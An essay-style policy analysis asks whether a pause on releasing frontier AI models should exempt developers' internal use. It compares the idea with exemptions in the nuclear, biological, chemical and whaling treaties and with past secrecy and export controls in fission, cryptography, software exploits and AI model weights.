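Companies also need sales to pay for chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. Financial Times figures collected by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* suggest how much one release can raise revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% in less than two months, to more than $40 billion, which the newspaper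 credited to the launch of GPT-5.6 in July.

But the headline of the same article supports the opposite conclusion. If customers mostly want Anthropic's cheaper models, the company would lose less by withholding its best one. Its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, and for at least part of that time the order on foreign nationals had taken its newest models off the market.

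Withholding a model also leaves more chips for research, since no customers are using the model. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that its researchers would soon use those chips. When security restrictions cut the computation going to Astra-class models by 59% in a week, about 85% of the freed computation went to other models.

*Model access for third-parties* gave about a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last to go on general sale. One commenter found even the possibility surprising and asked how companies would keep growing without better products. The author replied that they could keep selling older models, show the new ones privately to investors, move into other businesses or take government money. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September counts against the prediction. The author's other forecast, which is still open and more worrying, is that companies will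 probably never put superhuman AI researchers on general sale before they reach superintelligence.

Commercial pressure to release models is a poor safeguard against private use in the case that matters most. Buck expects this pressure to weaken if one company's models speed up its research enough to put it clearly ahead. That company could release less without fear of losing customers, when a few months of private use would be worth the most. A pause on all releases would remove the pressure at once, because no company would have to worry about a rival selling a better model first.

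## What happened when treaties let some members keep what others gave up?

A pause on releases that still allows internal use exempts whoever already holds the strongest models. Governments have written similar exemptions into treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but bars its other members from having them. The conventions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and whaling contain exceptions open to any member, though only some members have had the laboratories or ships to benefit much from them.

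### Five countries keep the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, uses a cut-off date to settle who may keep nuclear weapons. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and no other state can qualify.

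Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check its nuclear material. In return, Article IV gives all members a right to civil nuclear technology, and Article VI commits them to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline, and the treaty doesn't cap the five states' arsenals in the meantime or require those states to admit inspectors.

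The five used this freedom to keep building warheads. The world had roughly 40,000 when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. It now has a little over 12,000, but most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War and came through deals between Washington and Moscow. The last of those deals expired in February 2026. According to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report, that left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

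India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and publicly called it discriminatory. The UN General Assembly had asked in 1965 for a treaty with an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations", according to *NPT@50* (2020), a paper from the Indian think tank IDSA. In a top-secret 1968 memo, *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*, Husain conceded that India's complaint about the growth of existing arsenals was "purely tactical" and "does not carry much conviction". He took the treaty's weak link to disarmament more seriously. He also recorded that the Soviets and Americans had argued privately that they had to maintain their lead over China while China went on developing weapons. American AI companies now make much the same argument about their own lead.

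India exploded what it called a peaceful device in 1974 and tested weapons openly in 1998. Singh (1998), an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the later tests in the essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He called the old nonproliferation regime discriminatory, but he also pointed out that India sat between two nuclear powers, China and Pakistan. India would probably have wanted the bomb even under a fairer treaty. The unequal terms gave it a respectable public reason for keeping the option, and an unequal AI pause could give the same kind of reason to a government that wanted to stay out.

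The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) originally ran for 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. In the same package they agreed to complete a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. China tested a bomb four days later. That week, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, told the upper house of parliament that the NPT was flawed because it "legitimises nuclear weapons in the hands of five countries" (Rajya Sabha debate, *Need of Having a National Consensus for India's Nuclear Policy*, 1995).

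Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. The Middle East zone doesn't exist either. By agreeing to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, the countries without nuclear weapons had given up their best means of pressing for both, which was the threat to let the treaty lapse. An AI pause that expired unless its members renewed it would keep that pressure on those who hold the withheld systems.

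The members still meet every five years or so to review the treaty, and the May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the three deadlocked over a single regional issue, so the exemption does not seem to have been the direct cause. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle this time was a sentence about Iran. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a conference on the Middle East zone, an issue that did concern a promise from the 1995 package.

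In 2017, countries without nuclear weapons protested more directly by negotiating a treaty that bans possession for everyone. It now has 75 parties and 26 more signatories, together a majority of the world's countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that countries under American nuclear protection, including NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, have also stayed out. The new treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a plan to help victims of nuclear use and testing but no settled way to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

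Even so, the NPT has held up better than its critics expected. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. Of the four outside the original five, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. Around 190 countries have accepted plainly unequal terms for decades, and most of them got something in return, such as reactors, inspections of their neighbours or an ally's protection. A government holding a withheld AI model might win support in a similar way, by letting allies use the model or by defending their networks with it, though countries outside the alliance would have less reason to cooperate.

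### Research on germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 holds every member to the same rule. None may develop, produce or stockpile germs except in types and quantities that have a "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" purpose. A country may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine. In a New York Times investigation, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) identified two large loopholes. The convention does not define defensive research, and it provides no means of catching cheaters.

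The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest germ weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, occupied whole cities, and turned anthrax, smallpox and plague into weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. American intelligence had suspected a secret programme but learned its full extent only in the 1990s, after Soviet officials defected.

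The Soviet smallpox weapon broke the treaty, since no reading of "protective" covers such a weapon. The exemption still helped Moscow, which could insist that the work was defensive, and no inspector had a right to check. Iraq made the same claim about its own programme in the 1980s.

The American projects that the Times revealed in September 2001 are harder to judge. In Clear Vision, the CIA tried to buy a small Soviet germ bomb, failed, and built a replica to see how well it would spread its contents. In what the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, calls Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts anyone could buy. Both projects used harmless substitutes for real germs, and the CIA's bomb had no fuse. Another Pentagon agency planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported. The Russian vaccine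 had failed against the strain in hamsters, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether its own vaccine would work.

CIA lawyers thought the bomb was legal because its purpose was defensive. A State Department official replied that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it. The convention assigned no one to settle the dispute. The government also kept poor track of its own work. Officials told the Times that the Pentagon never reported the Nevada factory to the White House and that nobody briefed President Clinton on any of the programmes.

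At the time, members were negotiating a draft protocol that would have made them disclose where they did defensive research on likely weapon germs and open those sites to international visits. The sites would probably have included the Ohio laboratory that was to make the new anthrax. The Bush administration rejected the draft a few weeks before the Times story appeared. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that few states had expected it to reject both the text and the format of the talks. Administration officials told the Times that the secrecy of such projects was a significant reason for the rejection. But the Pentagon's spokesperson, Victoria Clarke, said it was "absolutely not" a reason and that the protocol would have made biodefence very hard.

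Other governments said little in public. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* quotes a European official who feared the news would "make it much easier for others to claim" that their own work was biodefence. According to the Acronym Institute, allies said privately that they would have shown their anger openly if the attacks of 11 September had not come a week later, so their silence is poor evidence that they didn't mind. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, called the research "foolish, but not illegal" and thought the government should have done it in the open.

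A legal article, *United States biodefense international law and the problem of intent*, uses the term "threat assessment" for work that explores a germ's potential as a weapon in order to develop countermeasures. AI laboratories do very similar work. To find out whether a hypothetical model, Heron, can break into a bank's computers, its developer has to ask it to try. If a pause exempted safety research, the developer could use Heron to design a better training method and call the work alignment research, perhaps sincerely. Without a definition of safety research and an outsider entitled to inspect the work, the exemption could cover nearly everything the pause was meant to stop.

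### A tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also permits protective work but sets numerical limits on it. The strictest limits apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, which include the nerve agents sarin and VX. Members may hold these only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the limits.

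| Who may hold or make Schedule 1 chemicals | Limit | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| A whole country | 1 tonne at any time, and no more than 1 tonne acquired in a year | Declarations to the treaty's inspection body |
| Its one main production site | Within the national tonne; no reaction vessel over 100 litres | Declaration and inspection |
| One other site for protective work | 10 kg a year | Declaration and inspection |
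| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical sites | 10 kg a year each | Declaration and inspection |
| Small laboratories, not for protective work | Under 100 g a year each | None |

A country that wants to open a new production site must describe it 180 days before work begins, with diagrams and a list of equipment. Each year it declares what the site made, used and stored, and what it expects to make next. Inspectors visit the site and can install monitoring instruments. The country must give 30 days' notice before sending any of the chemical abroad, and the recipient may not pass it on.

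Governments use the exemption to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. A tonne of sarin could kill many people, but it is tiny compared with the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members declared. The convention made them destroy all of it, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. No member can lawfully keep an arsenal, so countries have much less to resent than they do under the NPT.

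The known violations had little to do with the tonne of chemical agents that each member may keep. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and international investigators later found that it had used sarin in 2017. In 2018 attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent that wasn't then on Schedule 1. The next year, members voted to add this family of agents, which would then fall under the existing declaration rules, according to the treaty's inspection body (OPCW, 2020). The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. Any list of restricted AI models would need much faster updates.

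The exemption is fairly easy to police because inspectors can weigh sarin, making it takes particular ingredients and equipment, and researchers use it up. Demand is also low, since Schedule 1 chemicals have "little to no use" for permitted purposes, according to UK government inspection guidance (2016). An exemption for Heron would be harder to police because its weights fit on a few disks, copying them leaves the original intact, and every department in the company would like to use it.

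Computation would be the nearest equivalent of the tonne. Suppose a treaty let Heron run only at one declared site with 1,000 H100 chips, the yardstick Scher and colleagues use. At a fifth of their top speed, those chips would produce about 1.7 billion tokens a day. That would be plenty for safety tests, but the site would need more than 400 years to produce the 300 trillion tokens that Heron's training computation could have generated. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the power they drew, but they would also have to make sure nobody was running another copy elsewhere.

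### Whales killed for science

Under an exemption in Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention, any member government may permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government chooses the number, and the whalers may sell the meat. The government must report the permits and submit its plans to the whaling commission's scientific committee, which can comment on the plans but can't refuse them.

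In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986 and began a research hunt in the Antarctic the following season. Over 18 years, that hunt killed more than 6,700 minke whales. In 2005 Japan launched a larger programme, JARPA II, with annual targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over its Antarctic whaling programme. The court's summary, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), sets out a two-part test. The judges asked whether the programme involved scientific research at all, and then whether its design and conduct were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". A government's own opinion could not settle the matter. The judges compared the programme with its stated aims and did not try to define science or guess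 what officials secretly wanted.

JARPA II passed the first part of the test and failed the second. Japan had not shown why it needed to kill twice as many minke whales as before, and the court found no sign that it had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. Japan also never revised its targets, even though its catches didn't match them. It took 853 minke whales in the first season but 103 in 2012–13, and over seven seasons it took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which addressed the programme's objectives. The court voted 12 to 4 to order Japan to revoke the permits.

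A reviewer could apply this test to an AI laboratory without having to determine its motives. If a developer said it was running Heron for safety research, the reviewer would ask how many copies the study needed, how many the developer ran, whether a weaker public model would have done, and what the research produced. Delay would be a problem. Australia filed its case in May 2010 and won in March 2014, and the hunt continued during that time, which was long enough for seven six-month pauses.

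Japan said it would comply, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014), and it killed no whales in the Antarctic the next summer. But the ruling cancelled one set of permits and left Article VIII in place. Payne (2014) noted in *Australia v. Japan* that the ruling did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future whaling within the convention. In October 2015 Japan withdrew its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life. Two months later its ships sailed for the Antarctic under a new research plan, with a quota of 333 minke whales a year.

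Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters, so its Antarctic hunt ended when it gave up the exemption. Norway and Iceland had been more straightforward. Payne explains that the moratorium does not bind them because they objected to it, though Iceland entered its objection only when it rejoined the whaling commission in 2002. Other members at least knew that the two countries did not accept the moratorium, whereas Japan spent three decades arguing about what counts as research.

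### What made an exemption hold

| Treaty | Declared? | Capped? | Inspected? | Duty owed in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The five holders, but not their warheads | No | No, apart from civil sites they volunteer | Disarmament talks with no deadline; access to civil technology |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Only through voluntary reports | No number, only what the purpose justifies | No | None tied to protective research |
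| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, every year | Yes, 1 tonne per country | Yes | Destruction of existing stockpiles |
| Whaling convention | Yes, each permit | Only by the government using it | No; a committee reviews the plans | Sharing of research results |

Declaring an exemption did little to restrain its use. Japan reported every whaling permit, and everybody knew which five countries had the bomb. The chemical exemption stayed small because the treaty capped it and inspectors enforced the cap. Governments also cared least about this exemption, which may explain why they accepted the cap. Four treaties are too few to separate these causes. A strong AI model offers its owner something much closer to what the bomb offers than to what a tonne of sarin does, so governments would probably resist a cap on it.

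The duty that nuclear states took on in return helped persuade other states to accept the NPT, but it gave those states little leverage afterwards. The chemical treaty worked better on this point because it specified what possessors had to destroy and required inspectors to watch. A comparable duty for AI might be to publish safety results or share access by a fixed date. That date would have to fall within the pause, while other members could still refuse to renew it.

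The biggest difference with AI is that an exempted system can help its owner build a better one. A stockpile of sarin doesn't grow or help anyone invent a stronger nerve agent. The nuclear powers did improve their weapons under the NPT, as India complained, but engineers did that work at human speed. Heron could do much of the research on its own successor during a training halt, so its developer's lead would grow even with no extra copies of the model.

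A cap on computation, modeled on the chemical convention's cap, would slow this down but wouldn't prevent it, because even a small amount of computation is valuable if all of it goes into finding better algorithms. Members would also need a rule about what the model may work on. Such a rule would face the same problem as the biological convention, where the same experiment can be defensive or offensive depending on its purpose. Inspectors would have months rather than decades to determine that purpose.

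## What happened when governments restricted knowledge or exports but kept using the technology?

Governments have also kept technologies for themselves without a treaty stating who was exempt, by hiding the knowledge or refusing to export what they used at home. Their advantage lasts until someone else works out the same idea, steals it or finds another supplier.

| Technology | Who had it first | How long the lead lasted | Did outsiders notice? |
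|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | 4 years (1945–1949) | Yes, three years before the first test |
| Public-key encryption | GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | 6 years from idea to open publication (1970–1976) | No |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers | IBM and the NSA | About 16 years (1974–1990) | They noticed a secret but misjudged it |
| EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows | The NSA, reportedly | More than 5 years | Other hackers had related tools a year before the leak |
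| Strong commercial encryption | American companies and their customers at home | Very little by the late 1990s | Yes, the export rules were public |

### The physicists who stopped publishing

In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wanted his colleagues outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the plan he and his friends proposed that spring. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, the manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

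Leading British and American physicists agreed to this limited release, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. The team doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, and a misleading American press release suggested that the important results were already out. On 22 April 1939 the French team defeated the plan by publishing an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

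The fall of France made Americans more willing to withhold fission research. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee, which cleared the harmless ones for publication and showed the rest to a few researchers. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, emphasises that this arrangement was purely voluntary. Government research grew while papers were being withheld. The army and navy had provided $6,000 for materials in February 1940, and by November 1941 the government had approved 16 projects worth about $300,000.

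The most valuable secret was a measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found in 1940 that carbon would work, and Fermi reluctantly kept the measurement secret. German physicists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the measurement might have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker later judged secrecy less important, because German army officials learned that purer carbon might work but considered it too expensive.

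### How Flyorov read the silence

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Fission was then one of the busiest subjects in physics. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), Flyorov later found no new results on fission in American, British or German journals after the autumn of 1941. He reasoned that the leading researchers would not all have lost interest at once, so their governments must have made the work secret, most likely because they were working on a weapon. In 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

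He was right about the American and British programmes, though the silence in the journals was weaker evidence than it seemed. Smyth notes that most American physicists soon moved to other war work, so Breit's committee had hardly any papers left to hold back. German journals had gone quiet too, but Germany never came close to a bomb, so readers could infer from the silence that something was secret but not how large it was.

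Flyorov's letter probably did not decide the matter. Shamberg says it was added to numerous reports from Soviet agents, and the physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that it was unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Spies had obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. But an intelligence officer, Leonid Kvasnikov, had noticed the same gap in the journals, which led him to ask agents abroad to find the laboratories responsible.

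The Soviet atomic bomb project began in February 1943 and had only 25 scientists in its main laboratory in April 1944. Stalin gave it unlimited priority after the United States bombed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, though American strategists had assumed a Soviet bomb was about a decade away. Stolen designs saved Soviet scientists time, but the visible use of the bomb did more than the leaks to start the arms race.

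An AI laboratory's silence would be harder to interpret. Frontier companies already publish little about how they train their models, so an observer would not see a sudden drop in papers like the one that alarmed Flyorov.

### Secret ciphers

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages traditionally had to share a secret key first. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ proved that this was unnecessary, at least in theory. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found practical methods, as Ellis recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*.

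In one of Williamson's methods, two people openly agree on a base *x* and a number *q*. After each calculation, they divide by *q* and keep only the remainder. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *x*ᵃ, while the other picks a secret number *b* and sends *x*ᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, which gives both of them the shared key, *x*ᵃᵇ. With *x* = 2, *q* = 11, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, they send 8 and 5, and both get 4. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees both messages cannot in practice find the key.

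Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the same method in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published an equivalent of Cocks's method the next year. GCHQ did not disclose its earlier work until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Britain kept the invention from its own companies for years, but GCHQ seems to have made little use of its lead. In December 1977, when the idea was already public, Ellis wrote that GCHQ was considering possible applications.

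Differential cryptanalysis was a far more useful secret. IBM's designers knew of it by 1974, while they were working on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the American standard cipher in 1977. To use it, an attacker has the target's machine encrypt two messages, *a* and *b*, that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes the secret key *k* into a message with the XOR operation (⊕), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Because (*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*, the key cancels out of the difference between the messages. The attacker can predict how that difference will probably change over the cipher's 16 rounds, and use message pairs that change as predicted to work out parts of the key.

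Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that his team at IBM designed DES to resist differential cryptanalysis. To break DES this way, an attacker would need the target to encrypt more than 10¹⁵ bytes of text chosen by the attacker. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed the attack, which worked on many other ciphers. Other researchers published the method from 1990, most fully Biham and Shamir (1991), in *Differential cryptanalysis of DES-like cryptosystems*. For about 16 years before it was published, the NSA could have used the attack against foreign ciphers whose designers did not know they needed a defence, though what the agency actually read is still secret.

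IBM would not explain the design of DES, and many outsiders suspected a deliberate weakness. The part IBM was hiding made DES stronger, but they were right that the NSA had interfered. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) cites a declassified agency history showing that the NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight made guessing the key 256 times easier. In 1979 the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, called the accusation that it weakened DES "totally false". After that denial, the agency will have trouble getting people to believe what it says about an AI model.

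### The NSA asks to see papers first

By the late 1970s the NSA could no longer rely on being the only expert in cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography papers might break arms export law. Hellman presented his students' work himself at a conference that October, because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor could better withstand a prosecution. No one was prosecuted. Inman then sought a law to restrict publication, but it had no chance of passing Congress.

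*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes an arrangement in which authors would send the NSA a manuscript when they sent it to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes or a delay. An author who objected could go to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors did not have to take part or comply. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors.

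The NSA still worried, with reason, that a "blockbuster" paper might slip past it. It had already approved a grant application from Ronald Rivest, one of the MIT researchers, without realising what he would do with the money. The government could also impose secrecy orders on inventors who applied for patents, but the orders sometimes came too late to matter. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* describes three Israeli scientists who received one after presenting their result at conferences. They were released from the order after powerful people intervened.

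The voluntary review lasted about a decade before it "fell apart", in Inman's words, as uses for cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein had recognized that it would be hard to copy because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year. AI research is thousands of times larger.

Publication also did less damage than the NSA had feared. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users adopted the new ciphers more slowly than he expected, and that today he would ask how quickly researchers could make the ciphers available to protect companies. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) dates the agency's change of policy to the mid-1990s, when it moved from delaying the spread of encryption to helping companies secure their networks. It did so even though the people it spied on could use the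 same protection.

### Software flaws and EternalBlue

An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in popular software can tell the maker, who will patch it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. The US government decides which to do through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from about 2010. The White House published the current rules in November 2017.

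An agency that learns of a new, unpublished software flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one working day, and they then have five working days to agree or object. If the agencies can't settle a disagreement, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the CIA and the Defense Department, as well as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. They weigh the flaw's value for spying against how widely people use the software, how much harm an attack could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. If the board votes to disclose, the software's maker should hear within seven working days. The board must reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret every year.

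The US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws is more careful than any government's procedure for deciding whether to keep an AI model to itself. But it has large exceptions, since agreements with partners and sensitive operations can keep a flaw out of the process. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first.

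EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing and could take over a computer without its user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported, citing former officials, that the NSA used it for more than five years. The agency has never publicly confirmed this. After a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained some of the NSA's tools, the agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later.

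On 12 May, attackers used the NSA's exploit to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the health service's costs at £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June a second attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit and caused more than $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. The NSA was not solely to blame, since many victims had not installed a patch that was months old, but an earlier warning to Microsoft would have given them years to install it.

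The NSA may also have lost some of its tools by using them. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a hacking group, which others have linked to China, was using a version of an NSA tool by March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published the original. Symantec thought the group had probably captured it during an NSA attack. A withheld AI model is less exposed to this risk, because its user can send out an exploit written by the model and keep the model itself private.

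How long a flaw stays secret depends on who else is looking for it. In 2017 researchers at the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret exploits and found that they lasted nearly seven years on average. Outsiders discovered roughly 6% of a typical stockpile's flaws in a year. People had to find those flaws, but a model like Mythos Preview can now find thousands in a few weeks, so a government that keeps a flaw secret should expect a rival's model to find it much sooner.

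### Restricting exports while using the technology at home

Export controls are less secretive. Everyone can know that a country has a technology, and the government restricts only who else may buy it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries began meeting the next year, and the group now has 48 members. The members agree on lists of nuclear equipment and materials and on conditions for selling them. The buyer must promise not to make nuclear explosives and must accept inspections. Since 1992, a buyer that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state has also had to open all its nuclear activities to inspectors. Each government enforces the guidelines through its own export law. The members are especially reluctant to sell uranium enrichment equipment, but the guidelines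 cover only transfers, so they do not limit how much uranium a member enriches at home.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group could slow buyers down because a nuclear programme needs unusual materials and machines, but it was less able to protect knowledge. Before the group first met, Abdul Qadeer Khan had already seen centrifuge designs at a Dutch company that worked for a European enrichment project. He took copies to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its bombs, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India, whose nuclear test had prompted the controls, was cut off from most suppliers and built its own reactors. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule that buyers open all their nuclear sites to inspection. This allowed India to trade with the group's members while keeping its weapons, although it had never joined the Non-Proliferation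 Treaty.

American controls on encryption in the 1990s were much less effective, because the controlled product was mathematics and software. For much of the decade, US companies could sell programs with 128-bit keys at home but generally had to cut the keys to 40 bits for mass-market export. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser, using idle time on his institute's computers.

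Foreign customers did not have to accept weakened American encryption. By 1999, a survey led by George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The American government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000, but many web servers went on supporting the weak keys. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers and servers into using them, and the NSA's own website was among the vulnerable sites. The export controls left Americans less secure and gave them no lasting lead.

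### Export rules for AI models

The Biden administration wrote the first American export rule for model weights in January 2025, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with looser rules for sending them to companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries. Published models were exempt, and so were unpublished ones weaker than the best published model. Under the second exemption, controls on a model would have ended once a better one was published, since there was little point in guarding a model when anyone could download a better one.

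The rule would have covered the imaginary Heron, but Heron's developer could still have run the model in the United States for any purpose and sold its answers to foreign customers without giving them the weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so nobody learned whether it would have preserved an American lead. The Commerce order of June 2026 went further by also restricting foreigners' use of a model.

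China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It would restrict companies' deployment of listed models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

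Like the American framework, these controls apply to what leaves the country, so they would not stop Chinese laboratories or agencies from using a restricted model at home. Licensing open-source exports could matter more for the gap between internal and public access, because Chinese laboratories have published many of their best models. If such a release needs a license, the government can delay it while the developer keeps using the model.

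Both governments chose to control the weights, the part most like EternalBlue. Pakistan still had years of engineering to do after Khan stole the designs. Someone who stole Heron's 5 terabytes of weights would have a finished model that the developer could not patch. It would fit in the memory of 63 H100 chips, which cost about $2 million in 2025.

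## Do exemptions for the rule-makers weaken legitimacy and compliance?

A rule is legitimate if those it binds accept it as rightful, and they comply if they do what it requires. Governments often do only one of these. The Soviet Union publicly supported the ban on germ weapons while breaking it on an enormous scale. Many countries without nuclear weapons called the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) unfair, joined anyway and have kept to it for decades. Argentina described the treaty as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, and did not join until 1995.

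An AI pause that let the rule-makers keep using the models they withheld could therefore anger other governments without leading any of them to violate it. Whether they would violate it depends on why governments obey rules.

### Fairness or self-interest

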